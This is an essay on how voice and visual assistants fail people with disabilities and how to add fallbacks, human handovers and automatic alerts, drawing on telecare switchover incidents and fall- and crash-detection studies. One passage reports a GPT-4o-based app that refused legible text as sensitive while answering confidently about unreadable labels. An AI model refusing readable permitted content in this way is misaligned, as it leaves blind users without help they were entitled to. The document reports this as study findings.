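In 2023, two Virgin Media O2 customers died after their analogue lines were switched off and their alarms stopped working. Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover* reports that one died in June, six to eight days after the alarm failed, and the other in November, four to six days after. Nobody has formally linked the deaths to the alarm failures or the line changes. Virgin Media O2 said that it had not supplied the alarms, that it had no reason to think the disconnections played any role, and that both people had underlying health conditions. The government said it had no information on whether the failures contributed.

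The health conditions are weak evidence either way, since people often get an alarm because they are ill. But both alarms had stopped working for at least four days. A daily supervision signal would have revealed each fault at least three days before the death, though someone would still have had to act on it.

Virgin Media reported several serious incidents to Ofcom, which opened an investigation in December 2023. Two years later, Ofcom (2025) fined the company £23.8 million, which was 30% less than the original £34 million because the company admitted liability and settled.

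Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media's compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023), a case page that the regulator updated until January 2026, sets out the legal basis. Ofcom issued its decision under section 96C of the Communications Act 2003, for breaches of General Condition C5.2 between August 2022 and December 2023. This condition requires phone companies to have clear and effective policies for treating vulnerable customers fairly, and to follow them. Ofcom found two breaches:

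- Virgin Media did not properly identify and record which customers had telecare. There were large gaps in its screening, so some customers missed the support they should have received.
- It disconnected customers whom it knew to have telecare because they had not engaged with the move to digital lines. It was reasonably aware of the risks, and the practice went against its own policy. While the disconnection lasted, their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre.

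The second finding is more serious for the design of assistants, because better records would not have prevented the problem. Virgin Media disconnected people for not responding, although someone who depends on an alarm may be unable to read a letter or answer the phone. It now keeps contacting such customers instead of disconnecting them.

Ofcom refers to thousands of customers at direct risk of harm, but the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* notes that neither Ofcom nor Virgin Media gave an exact number or said how long people remained at risk. Virgin Media later contacted 42,991 telecare customers to help them with the move, but that figure isn't a count of those it had disconnected. The company said it had completed most of its migrations without problems.

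Ofcom also investigated whether Virgin Media broke a separate rule, General Condition A3.2(b), on uninterrupted access to emergency organisations. It made no finding on that rule, saying it had prioritised the treatment of vulnerable customers. The fine therefore punishes Virgin Media for failing to follow its own policy on vulnerable people, and does not establish a general duty to keep telecare alarms connected.

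### The position before January 2027

The old analogue phone network is due to close on 31 January 2027. Openreach, the BT subsidiary that maintains most of Britain's phone lines, had about 2.5 million lines left to move in April 2026 and 1.9 million in June. Euronews' *One million UK customers at risk as end of analogue phone line looms* (2026) put the number at a million in early November. These figures cover all kinds of phone lines, only some of which have an alarm attached.

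Openreach expects to miss some lines, probably in the high tens of thousands, and will move those it can to a temporary service called Emergency Voice Access. Jackson (2026), in *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off*, reported that this service carries ordinary calls but not critical alarm signals. Openreach has since decided to keep broadband running on these lines where possible, according to Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*.

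Openreach's pilot excluded lines that phone companies had identified as belonging to vulnerable customers, who have other arrangements. The danger is to vulnerable people whom nobody has identified, who could pick up the phone in February, hear a dial tone and conclude that the alarm works too. The service would be degraded but seem normal, with no announcement to correct that impression.

Some business lines will have no fallback. Business Quarter's *Openreach warns over remaining legacy connections* (2026) reported in late November that about 44,000 business services were still at risk of disconnection. Alarm systems shared by a whole building are a particular concern because one missed line could affect every resident. In October, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare and the digital switchover* (2026) warned that many housing providers still used analogue alarm systems.

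The most detailed figures on councils come from spring 2025, so they will have changed. *Digital switchover*, a survey by Partners in Care and Health, found that 16 of 63 councils had fully digital alarms, 34 had upgraded more than half, and 13 had upgraded fewer than half or none. All but one of the councils that answered were very or fairly confident of managing the change with little disruption. Yet of the 42 that answered a question about matching their telecare users with phone companies' records, 19 did not know what share they had matched. Their confidence might still have been justified where every alarm was already digital, but elsewhere it had little basis.

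By July 2026, TSA (2026) was warning that many analogue alarms remained in use and that more calls were failing. It feared that some organisations would run out of time, since buying replacements alone can take six to eight months. A council that started buying in July could expect to finish between January and March 2027, and would still have to install the alarms.

### When the assistant itself breaks

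The assistant can fail while the power, the router and the phone line are all working. This happened in October 2025, when a fault in Amazon's cloud affected Alexa speakers. A battery in Ruth's house would not have helped, but local commands and a separate help phrase could have.

A smaller fault can disable just the function the user needs. In June 2026, drivers found that Gemini, Google's language-model assistant, could not place calls through Android Auto, the software that connects a phone to a car's screen. McNeal (2026) reported in *Gemini call bug on Android Auto leaves drivers staring at error messages* that dozens of users received the message "Something went wrong. Please try again." Trying again and clearing the app's data didn't help, but switching back to the older Google Assistant did.

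Google soon released a fix, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Google issues quick fix for broken Android Auto phone calls*. Users had to install it by updating the app from Google's online store. This is easy for someone holding a phone, but impossible for a driver in a tunnel or a person who cannot use a screen. Both the update and the other remedy, switching back to the older assistant, required the user to have another way to operate the phone.

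Drivers with certain folding Motorola phones could not place calls through Android Auto while the phone was closed. An error message told them to open it, after which calls worked. According to The News International's *Android Auto's Razr calling bug just got worse with Gemini* (2026), going back to Google Assistant had previously solved this problem too, but by September Google had removed Assistant from Android.

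These reports come from user forums, so they don't show how many people had the fault. It probably affected a small share of drivers, perhaps too few to notice in an average success rate, but those drivers are the people who most need the older assistant.

### Remove the old path only after testing the new one

Telecare and Gemini both suggest that a company should remove an old path only after showing that the new one works for each person who depends on it. A good average is not enough, because if the new path works for 99% of 100,000 dependent users, removing the old one cuts off 1,000 people.

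Openreach now offers a service that follows this rule. Its engineers visit a home, switch the line and test the alarm with the monitoring centre (Openreach, 2025). If the alarm doesn't work on the new line, they move it and the phone back to the copper line, and the telecare provider arranges a replacement alarm before a follow-up visit. The pilot moved more than a thousand customers, and Openreach reports no disruption to their alarms. It doesn't say how many alarms failed the test, which would show how many people would have lost a working alarm if the engineers hadn't tested it.

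An assistant company can keep the old calling function on each account until the new one has completed a call from that home, since it can't send an engineer to every home. Ruth should make the test call herself, by voice, from her bed, and her sister should confirm that she can hear Ruth. Someone should then unplug the router so that Ruth can repeat the test. If the new version fails, Ruth should be able to return to the old one by voice.

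Waiting for a test also carries risk, because the old line may be failing too. Openreach's former chief executive said that the analogue network was "falling to bits" and that spare parts were unobtainable. Suppose an old line has a 10% chance of breaking down in a year, and an untested switch would leave 5% of alarms dead. Waiting three months for a test carries a risk of about 2.5%, but after six months the risk is about the same as switching without one. The rule therefore needs a deadline for the test, and the company should visit the people at greatest risk first. If a line is still untested at the deadline, somebody has to go to the house, because the rule exists to prevent people from being disconnected.

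It also needs one organisation to be responsible for the result. Hamblin and Whitfield describe phone companies, councils and telecare services blaming each other while users went without protection. Virgin Media O2 complained that councils often responded slowly or not at all, and said that it supplied only the network. Both statements may be true, but they don't help a user with a dead alarm work out whom to call.

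### What fallbacks cost and how they go stale

A company may object that fallbacks are expensive and that few people will ever use them. Suppose Ruth's internet or power is out for a total of 20 hours a year, and she urgently needs help six times a year at random moments. The expected number of urgent calls during an outage is then

$$6 \times \frac{20}{8760} \approx 0.014 \text{ per year,}$$

or one in about 73 years. If a SIM card, a battery and their upkeep cost £60 a year, each rescued call costs around £4,400. Among 100,000 such users, there would be almost 1,400 of these calls every year.

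That price seems low for a call about a ventilator hose but high for one about a dropped blanket. The estimate is also probably too high, because emergencies are more likely during an outage. A power cut can stop medical equipment and heating, and it leaves people moving around in the dark. If Ruth is ten times as likely to need help during an outage, the cost falls to about £440 per call.

Telecare equipment costs are in the same range. Hamblin and Whitfield cite a 2018 estimate by Liverpool City Council that moving 4,000 users to alarms with SIM cards would cost £234,000, or £58.50 each. Phone companies will pay Openreach £35 a month before tax for Emergency Voice Access, so two months of this stopgap cost more than the alarm did at 2018 prices. But councils have very little money to spare, and may be unable to afford even a small sum per person across an entire service.

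These figures justify a help phrase and a battery for people who depend on the assistant, but not a complete language model in every speaker. The company could offer the fallback to anyone who says they need it. Some people would take it without needing it, but that is a smaller problem than leaving out someone like Ruth.

The harder problem is that the fallback can go out of date. Ruth's sister may change her number, the battery will age, and Ruth's voice may gradually stop matching the recordings used to train the recogniser. Dialling an old number without warning is worse than telling Ruth that the call can't be made, because she would wait for help that isn't coming. The speaker should copy her contacts from the main assistant whenever it is online, and the supervision signal should report an ageing battery or an inactive SIM card.

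The best protection is to use the fallback every day. If the speaker always handles "turn off the light" locally, even when the internet works, Ruth will find out within hours that an update has broken the local recogniser. The help phrase needs a deliberate test, perhaps once a month with her sister on the other end. A small set of commands makes testing practical, since a carer can try five phrases during a visit but not fifty.

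## When to hand the request to a person

A help phrase that works during a power cut is useful only if somebody answers the call and can work out what Ruth needs. A person may also be able to finish an everyday request that the assistant hasn't understood after a retry or two, if the assistant passes on enough information.

### Escalation and alerts

Escalation differs from an alert in that the user has asked for something and can still hear and answer the person who receives the request.

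When Ruth says "call for help" and the speaker connects her to an operator, it is escalating her request. Texting her sister that Ruth has called for help is an alert, even though Ruth asked for help, because Ruth can't hear the reply or correct the message. A fall detector that opens a two-way call starts with an alert, which becomes escalation if Ruth answers and says what she wants.

The assistant can hand a request to a person without the user asking it to. If she asks for the radio and the assistant fails twice, it can phone her carer and pass on the request while keeping her in the conversation. But it should tell her before it calls, since she might prefer to go without the radio.

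### The handover

The assistant should hand the request to a person when Ruth asks for one, when it reaches its retry limit, or when she wants something it cannot do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook on AI systems that carry out tasks, gives similar triggers: lack of progress, uncertainty, and a task beyond the system's abilities. It also lists five things the person taking over should receive. The right-hand column adapts them to a call for help from Ruth.

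| What the guide asks for | What Ruth's assistant could pass on |
|---|---|
| The original goal, word for word | The recording of her request, with the transcript marked as uncertain |
| What the system has done and tried | "I called her sister twice and reached voicemail." |
| The reason for the handover | "I can't understand what she needs." |
| The state of the task, so that work can resume | An open line to the speaker, and anything she has already confirmed |
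| A suggested next step, labelled as a suggestion | "She may be short of breath. This is a guess." |

Ruth's helper needs the recording because a transcript of dysarthric speech may read fluently but be wrong. The helper also needs Ruth's address, the room she is in, a way into the house, a number that rings on her speaker, and a note on how she communicates.

The guide describes a health system in which one program passes its recommendation to a second, which can then involve a clinician. Only involving the clinician is escalation as defined here, because until then no person knows about the request.

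Whom to call depends on the request. A carer can sort out the radio at the next visit, but a call for help needs someone now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth's sister answers 60% of calls at night and understands her 90% of the time, so calling her works 54% of the time. A monitoring centre answers 98% of calls, but its operators understand Ruth only 30% of the time, so calling it works 29% of the time. Trying both would work about two thirds of the time if the failures are independent. If the assistant tells the operator, in a clear synthetic voice, who is calling and that she needs help, and the operator will send someone on that basis, calling the centre works 98% of the time and trying both works 99% of the time. This suggests that a good message can matter more than the order of the calls. For speed, the assistant should ring both at once.

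While Ruth waits, the assistant should tell her whom it is calling and whether the phone is still ringing. Once somebody answers, it should tell her that a person can hear her.

The assistant must not count voicemail as an answer, or Ruth will have to work out the next step herself, as Todd Neva did. It could ask whoever picks up to press 1 to accept the request, which a voicemail system won't do, and call the next person if no one presses it. If no one on the list answers, it should tell Ruth, sound the siren if it has one, and go through the list again.

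### Alexa Emergency Assist

Amazon sells a service in the United States that hands emergencies to a person. A subscriber says "Alexa, call for help", and the Echo connects to a trained agent who can request police, firefighters or an ambulance. Amazon says the agents work for Rapid Response Monitoring Services. The service is separate from 911, which Alexa doesn't call by default, probably in part because emergency calling carries legal duties. It costs $5.99 a month or $59 a year, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa Emergency Assist*.

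According to Amazon's *Urgent Response FAQs*, the agent receives the caller's name, phone number and emergency address, the name of the Echo, and any "critical information" the household has entered, such as medical conditions or how to get into the home. An ambulance crew can use an Echo name like "Ruth's bedroom" to find the right room. The FAQs do not list a recording of the original request among the things the agent receives.

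The agent doesn't send help automatically. Somebody has to tell the agent what the emergency is. If the line drops or the caller hangs up without speaking, the agent may ring the Echo, even in do-not-disturb mode. If nobody answers, the agent calls up to three emergency contacts and asks for permission to send help. Similarly, according to Amazon's *Emergency Contacts FAQs*, if the agent cannot communicate with a caller, the agent may ask the household's "primary" contact whether to send the emergency services.

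So Ruth's own call may not be enough, because if the agent can't understand her, the decision could pass to her sister, who may be asleep with her phone off. Amazon's FAQs don't cover what the agent does if no contact answers, so the household should ask before relying on the service. The primary contact should be the person most likely to pick up at 3 a.m., who may be a neighbour. The household could write in the critical information, "Ruth has a speech impairment. If you hear her but can't understand her, send an ambulance." It should also ask whether agents would treat such a note as permission.

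The subscription also sends up to 25 contacts a text message and an app notification when the call starts and again when it ends. The first message contains the caller's name and the name of the Echo, so Ruth's sister would learn that Ruth had called but not why. Texts don't reach a contact whose number is wrong, who has opted out, or who has only a landline that can't receive them.

Emergency Assist stops working during even a brief power cut or internet outage. Amazon suggests using the Alexa app on a phone with mobile data instead, which does not help Ruth. People who cannot speak can type "call for help" in the same app, according to Amazon's *Call Urgent Response with Alexa Emergency Assist*, but this still starts a call to an agent.

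Ruth can test the service from her bed by saying "Alexa, test the emergency helpline" and waiting for a message that the test succeeded. The test checks the phrase and the connection, but not whether an agent would understand her. Drivers have a particular reason to test, because one Amazon page includes the Echo Auto, a device for cars, while another, *What is Alexa Emergency Assist?*, excludes "on-the-go" Echo devices.

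A simpler option doesn't need the subscription. *Can Amazon Alexa call 911?*, from Tom's Guide, explains that a household can name an emergency contact whom Alexa tries to call and text. This option depends on that one person answering. Alexa accepts several phrases, including the single word "help", which might suit Ruth better than a full sentence.

### Google's speakers and alarm pendants

Google's speakers have no spoken equivalent of Emergency Assist. They can place calls in three ways, and Google lists emergency calls as unavailable in all three. A Google Home Premium subscription, which costs $10 a month or $100 a year for the standard plan (Google, 2026), includes emergency calling in the US, but only in the phone app. A speaker can recognise a smoke alarm and notify the phone, but it cannot contact the emergency services itself (Google, *Learn about sound detection for speakers &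 displays*). If an emergency call drops, the operator rings the user's mobile (Google, *Troubleshoot emergency calling*). Ruth could not use any of these features because they all require the user to have a phone to hand. She also couldn't use the emergency function on Android phones, which Mehta describes as needing five presses of the power button.

She could still ask a Google speaker to call her sister. The call would normally show up as a private or unknown number, which people often ignore. If her sister missed it, she could not call back from an ordinary phone, because the speakers accept incoming calls only through Google Meet, Google's video-calling service. Outside the US and Canada, the speakers also make calls only through Meet.

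Apple's HomePod accepts "call 911" as a spoken command, but Komando, writing for Fox News, notes that it needs a connection to an iPhone.

In Britain, Ruth would probably rely on telecare. With a pendant, she wouldn't have to speak at first, because the operator knows whose home the call comes from. Monitoring centres handle most calls without the emergency services, so those callers presumably need a relative, a carer or a conversation. When an assistant fails to carry out a request, the user often needs the same things.

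Ruth can't press a pendant, but a head or foot switch could send the same signal if the alarm accepts one. So could a speaker that recognises her help phrase. Before relying on either, the household should agree with the centre on what its operators will do when they hear her but can't understand her.

### When an AI describes what a blind person cannot see

Visual assistants for blind people can give a clear but wrong answer with no sign of the error. Be My Eyes, a phone app, connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. Since 2023 it has also offered Be My AI, which describes photos and answers questions about them. A rival service, Aira, uses professional interpreters.

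*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 blind or low-vision people used a similar app, which the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for two weeks in late 2024. The participants submitted 551 diary entries, most of which included a photo, a description, their follow-up questions and a rating. The researchers checked the app's replies against the photos.

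The app's first descriptions were error-free 91.8% of the time. But it gave partly or wholly false answers to 122 (22.2%) of the 549 follow-up questions that the photos could have answered. It did worst on questions about text, where 54 of its 118 answers (46%) contained false information. The mistakes were easy to miss, such as a wrong cooking time or a 100 mg dose of medicine confused with 200 mg.

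Participants nevertheless rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came when they could check an answer at once. The app told one man that his cheese had no blue mould, but a friend beside him could see some. Without the friend, he might have rated that answer highly. The average therefore probably includes trust in errors that nobody noticed.

Handing the request to a person whenever the app refused would also have worked poorly. The app declined 28 questions about text, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive, but it answered confidently when the text was unreadable. Strangers would therefore have received private letters that were legible, while the AI would still have answered questions about labels it couldn't read.

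The participants were experienced users whom the researchers had told not to base critical decisions on the app alone, and the model is now old. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes, but users still wouldn't know which answers contained them. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), about blind people who make 3D models, calls this a fundamental problem and cites research in which blind users sometimes treated AI as more reliable than it was. Giving users the source doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a prototype that answers questions about scientific documents and keeps the original PDF, but acknowledges that checking answers against the PDF may not be practical for a blind reader.

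A better trigger is the harm a wrong answer could do. The app should offer a human check whenever the question concerns a dose, an allergen or spoiled food, however confident it is, and the user should be able to request one at any time. Aira already lets users ask an interpreter to check an AI description for free (Aira, 2024). According to a user's account on AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer*, the interpreter sends back either an "OK" or a revised description.

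### How a volunteer found the stain

Checking a single photo can still fail if the photo doesn't show the right thing. In *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026), a blind Danish woman, whom the researchers call Laura, had spilled something on her bed and wanted to find the stain. She first showed the blanket to ChatGPT's voice mode, which could see through her phone's camera. It told her the area looked clean and she was "good to go". She moved the phone, cleared clothes away and asked again several times, but it never suggested where to point the camera. Then she called a Be My Eyes volunteer.

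At first the volunteer couldn't see a stain either. She asked Laura to back up, touch the camera, and put her hand on the bed directly below it, so that they both knew where the camera was pointing. She then told Laura to move her hand to the right, and said "right there" when the spot came into view. Laura scratched it with her fingers, and the volunteer confirmed that she had the right place.

This example involves only one user and one blanket, and the AI tried first, so the bed may already have been tidier when the volunteer started. Still, the transcript shows why the user has to stay in the exchange. The volunteer succeeded by telling Laura how to move her hands, which she could not have done if the app had only forwarded a photo.

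Many users already combine help from AI with help from people. Xie, Yu and colleagues interviewed 14 users of Be My AI for *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025). These users described turning to human assistants when the AI invented details or missed what they wanted. Be My Eyes reports in *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* (2025) that calls to volunteers have risen alongside use of the AI, but it gives no figures.

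Aira says it and Google have also tested a live AI interpreter, based on Google's Project Astra, with human interpreters supervising for safety. A supervisor can catch mistakes the user would never notice. But if each session needs its own supervisor, the AI saves no labour.

### Cost and delay

People are expensive compared with software. In the home recordings by Mahmood and colleagues, users in 15 homes gave up on 186 problems in four weeks, or about 160 per home per year. If a person spent three minutes on each and cost $20 an hour, the bill would be roughly $160 per home per year, nearly three times the price of Emergency Assist, not counting the time spent waiting for calls. An assistant could reduce this cost by saving minor problems for a carer's next visit and using immediate help only when waiting would do harm.

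Delay is harder to avoid. Volunteers answer only when they are free, which is acceptable for matching a shirt but not for a pedestrian in the middle of a road. The assistant can save time by dialling before it gives up. In a possible emergency, it could ring the monitoring centre while it reads Ruth the short list of choices, and add her answer to the message if she gives one. Some calls would be unnecessary, but Ruth would no longer spend 20 seconds on the list before starting to wait for an operator.

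### Making an unclear caller understood

Strangers may understand severe dysarthria no better than a machine does, so Ruth can end up still repeating herself after a handover. It helps to call people who are used to her speech first, though even they miss a lot. Unlike a failed recogniser, a person can change how the conversation works. An operator who knows that one hum means yes and two mean no can find out whether Ruth is in pain without understanding a word she says.

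The operator has to know this in advance, so the assistant sends a *speech profile* with each handover. This is a short note on how the person communicates, which they and their household write together. Ruth's might say that she understands everything, needs time to finish, and can hum her answers.

If the centre cannot receive notes, the assistant can speak a prepared message when someone answers: "Ruth is on this line and needs help. She can hear you, but her speech is hard to understand. Please ask yes-or-no questions. One hum means yes." It should then give her address and stay quiet so she can answer. The message should mention Ruth first, because an operator who hears a synthetic voice may take it for an advertisement and hang up. The message must separate facts from guesses. If the assistant announces a suspected heart attack as though Ruth had reported one, the ambulance crew may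 prepare for the wrong emergency.

### What the helper gets to see and hear

A handover can expose things the user would rather keep private. In the diary study, 91 of the 551 entries (16.5%) contained sensitive material such as medical details, finances or faces. Be My Eyes mentions a woman who prefers the AI when her kitchen is messy, because she doesn't want a stranger to see it. Ruth may have to choose between telling her sister about a toileting accident and telling an operator she will never meet, and she may well prefer the operator.

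The user should be able to set different contacts for different subjects, and to refuse a handover when the request isn't urgent. For everyday requests, the assistant should send only the recording of the request that failed, and delete the recording once someone has dealt with the request. The user might also agree beforehand to share her medical details and front door code in an emergency.

Ruth should also always know when someone can hear the room. Google's speakers already announce when a member of the household starts listening through the phone app. Ruth's speaker should tell her when a helper joins and when the helper leaves, so she doesn't lie there talking to someone who has hung up.

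## When to alert someone without being asked

A handover starts with a request, which an unconscious user cannot make. An *unrequested alert* is one the assistant sends without being asked because something suggests that the user is in danger. The assistant may have detected a fall, a car crash, a smoke alarm or distress in the user's voice. It may also have asked a question and heard no answer, or failed at several requests in a row.

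### What the signals are worth

A smoke alarm means much the same in every home, but the meaning of most other signals depends on the person. Suppose 10% of a clear speaker's requests fail and 40% of Ruth's do. If failures are independent, the chance that any three requests in a row all fail is 0.1% for the clear speaker and 6.4% for Ruth. An assistant that alerted Ruth's sister after every three failures in a row could alert her daily. After a run of failures, the assistant should ask Ruth a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you need help?", and alert her sister only if Ruth says yes or something else is unusual, such as the hour.

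Signs of distress in the voice have the same weakness. Ruth's normal speech may sound strained to software trained on typical voices, so the assistant should compare her voice with recordings of her on an ordinary day.

*PATROL*, a paper on monitoring older people, describes a system that prompted people if they were five minutes late for a critical activity, such as taking medication, or 30 minutes late for other activities. If they did not respond, it alerted a carer. The paper lists two objections: people's preferred times are hard to determine, and someone in an emergency may be unable to respond. The second objection supports using check-ins, because a missing response triggers the alert. A check-in could still go wrong for Ruth, because she may answer "I'm fine" and the assistant may not understand her.

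### From detection to call

The usual sequence is detection, a loud prompt, a limited time to cancel, and a call. Apple describes a typical version for its watch, and each step relies on assumptions about the wearer.

| Step | What the watch does | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Registers a hard fall | The wearer lands hard |
| Prompt | Taps the wrist, sounds an alarm and shows a message | The wearer can feel, hear or see it |
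| Wait | Starts a countdown after about a minute of stillness, but leaves the decision to a wearer who is moving | A wearer who can move can also respond |
| Cancel window | Counts down for 30 seconds with a louder alert | The wearer can tap "Cancel" |
| Call | Dials the emergency services, plays a recorded message and gives the location | The wearer can explain a mistake aloud |

If Ruth normally lies still, a minute of stillness does not indicate whether she is hurt. Because she cannot tap the screen, she could not cancel the call in the 30 seconds allowed after a false detection, and she would then have to explain the mistake to a stranger. A person who has fallen and can wave an arm but not reach the screen has the opposite problem, because the watch will not call automatically while they keep moving.

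Google's Pixel Watch 3, which can detect that the wearer's pulse has stopped, offers easier ways to cancel. It first vibrates, and after about 15 seconds it plays a loud sound and starts a countdown. It tries to call only if the wearer stays unresponsive for 35 seconds (Shah and Sunshine, 2025, *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*). The wearer can cancel by tapping a button or rotating the wrist. According to Google, the watch also dismisses the first check-in without any action from the wearer if it finds a pulse. After a suspected fall, Ruth's speaker could likewise dismiss its check-in if a sensor under the mattress shows she is still in bed.

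### The share of alerts that are genuine

Let $R$ be the number of real emergencies a year, $d$ the share that the device detects, and $F$ the number of false detections a year. As before, $k$ is the chance that the user manages to stop an alert she does not want. If nobody cancels a genuine alert, the share of alerts that are genuine is

$$\frac{Rd}{Rd+F(1-k)}.$$

Suppose there are two real emergencies a year, the device detects 90% of them, and it also makes 12 false detections. The user tries to cancel every false one, but the device may not register the attempt.

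| Cancellations the device registers | Genuine alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 12 | 13% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 6 | 23% |

The second row could describe a clear speaker and the third row Ruth. The detector is equally accurate for both, and both try equally hard to cancel, but Ruth's contacts receive five times as many false alerts. The company would have to cut false detections from 12 a year to 2.4 to raise her share to 60% through better detection alone. Adding a second way to cancel may be easier. If a head switch caught 80% of the cancellations that the microphone missed, $k$ would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and her share would reach 60%.

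Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates*, measured how quickly people cancel an alarm. They gave 26 people a watch that raised alarms at random times between noon and 10 p.m., and asked them to cancel each one by tapping the screen as fast as they could. Within ten seconds, people cancelled 98.3% of the alarms that vibrated, but only 89.4% of those that only beeped. Within 20 seconds, the figures were 99.6% and 95.5%.

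Hup and colleagues cite a cardiac arrest detector that makes 511 false detections per user a year. With a ten-second window, about nine of these would reach the emergency services if the watch vibrated. By the same arithmetic, about 54 would reach them if it only beeped, or about one a week. A bedside speaker can only make a sound, although it can be much louder than the watches in the experiment.

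The conditions were also favourable, because the participants were awake, could use their hands, expected the alarms, and were competing for small cash prizes. Hup and colleagues suggest a longer window at night, and Ruth may need one by day as well, so that she can say "stop" twice. The extra delay does only modest harm, even in a cardiac arrest. By Hup and colleagues' figure, each minute before the first shock lowers the chance of survival by 6%, so ten more seconds would lower it by about 1%.

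### How well the detectors work

A fall detector can score well in a study and still raise too many false alarms to be usable at home. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* describes software tested on recordings of real falls. The most promising method caught over 80% of the falls but raised a false alarm every two hours. The paper also notes that a specificity of 95.5%, meaning the software correctly dismissed 95.5% of stretches without a fall, amounted to more than five false alarms an hour.

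Testing on simulated falls in a laboratory also makes the software look better than it is. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) found that most development relied on simulated falls and that performance was poor on real-world data. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems on phones and watches still have difficulty detecting soft falls, such as the Echo owner's slide off her desk chair.

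Fall detectors work particularly badly for wheelchair users. *Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* (Rice, Peeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that current devices do not accurately detect falls from wheelchairs and scooters, although 80% of the people who have such a fall need help to recover. The team reports accuracy above 99% for its own software, which is promising, but it does not give the number of false alarms per day, so it is unclear whether people would tolerate the device.

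The Pixel Watch's pulse detector raises far fewer false alarms. *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch* reports one unintended emergency call per 21.67 years of wear, and a detection rate of 67% when researchers cut off the blood supply to the wrist to imitate a stopped heart. Unintended calls were rare largely because wearers cancelled 30 of 31 false detections. Without their responses, the watch would have made 1.43 unintended calls a year per user. A Google scientist interviewed in UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) says the false alarm rate has been lower since the launch than in the trials, but gives no figure.

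Even so, most of its calls are probably false, because cardiac arrests are rare. If one wearer in 2,000 has an unwitnessed cardiac arrest each year, the trial figures imply that 1,000 wearers would generate about 46 false calls and 0.34 real ones a year, or roughly 137 false calls for each real one.

### Crash detection and emergency call centres

New car models in Europe must have eCall, which phones the emergency number automatically after a severe crash or when someone presses a button. The best data come from *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland* (Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 19,886 incidents with an eCall between April 2021 and September 2025 and classed 80.6% as invalid. Many of these came from someone pressing the button, often by accident. Of the 2,905 automatic calls, which nobody requested, 55.3% were invalid.

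The true share of automatic false alarms may be higher, because the study counts a call as valid if it led to an official task, such as sending out a crew, whatever the crew found. Rescue workers interviewed for the study said almost all the activations they had encountered were false. One crew searched a busy street for a car that turned out to be driving normally.

British call handlers did not pass on about a third of automatic eCalls in 2024, which Reed (2025) treats as false alarms in *Spoiler Alert*. Other devices sent dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, more than 300 accidental alerts in one weekend in 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025). Livermore Fire in California attributes some of the false calls from Apple's crash detection to roller coasters, intense sports and dropped phones.

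A false call takes little of a dispatcher's time. The invalid calls in Finland averaged 39.5 seconds, so all 16,033 took about 176 hours, or 40 hours a year for the whole country. The dispatchers did not yet consider them a problem. Sending a crew is much worse, because it ties up a vehicle that somebody else may need, and driving there at speed endangers the crew and other road users.

Screening by a person removes most false calls. Some carmakers route eCalls through their own service centres. Only 1.9% of the calls these centres passed on were invalid, compared with 87.6% of those that went directly to the emergency services. These figures do not show how many genuine calls the centres held back. Dispatchers also complained of delays, sometimes so long that other callers had already reported the crash.

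Telecare centres do similar work. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* analysed 4,409 alarms from 216 people in the Czech Republic. Users set off most of the alarms with a button. More than half were accidental, and only 16.6% required the centre to intervene.

### Rescues

*Wearable saving lives* (Jansen, Jaspers Focks and colleagues, 2026) describes how an unrequested alert very probably saved a 69-year-old man's life. His heart stopped while he was running alone, and he collapsed behind a hedge on a dead-end road. His Apple Watch detected the fall, called 112 and alerted his emergency contacts. His family reached him and began chest compressions six or seven minutes after the collapse. The ambulance arrived about a minute and a half later, and he recovered fully.

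Other reports have less medical detail. *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious* (Heisler, 2026) describes how a watch helped responders reach an injured mountain biker. *Man credits Apple Watch with saving his life after collapsing at home* (Miller, 2026) is about a man in Cincinnati. 9to5Mac's *Apple and others need to consult emergency services over automatic SOS calls* recounts how a watch summoned help for an 80-year-old woman in Germany who had fallen while alone at home. Finnish rescue workers told Mesimäki and colleagues about a motorcyclist who left the road and could not call for help. His iPhone reported the crash and its location, and he survived.

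These cases prove that the alerts can work. They cannot show how often, because a watch that misses a fall rarely makes the news.

### The case for alerting by default

The argument for sending alerts unless the user has opted out assumes that delay can kill, that the user may be unable to ask for help, and that a false alert does little harm. The last assumption is the weakest.

A delay in getting help can kill. According to Shah and Sunshine, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation. They also report that survival in the Seattle area was 20% when somebody witnessed the arrest and 4% when nobody did. A watch could not close that whole gap, because it cannot start chest compressions as a witness can. For falls, *A Feasibility Study of the Use of Smartwatches* cites a 50% probability of death among people who lie unassisted for more than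 an hour. Some of them would have died anyway, since the frailest people are the least able to get up.

But an automatic alert saves time only if nobody else would have called soon. Among the fatal Finnish crashes without an eCall, other people reported 85% within about five minutes. That helps explain why Mesimäki and colleagues calculate that automatic eCall saved only about one life between 2019 and 2023. Traficom, the agency that commissioned their study, says the researchers did not identify any specific accident in which eCall prevented a death.

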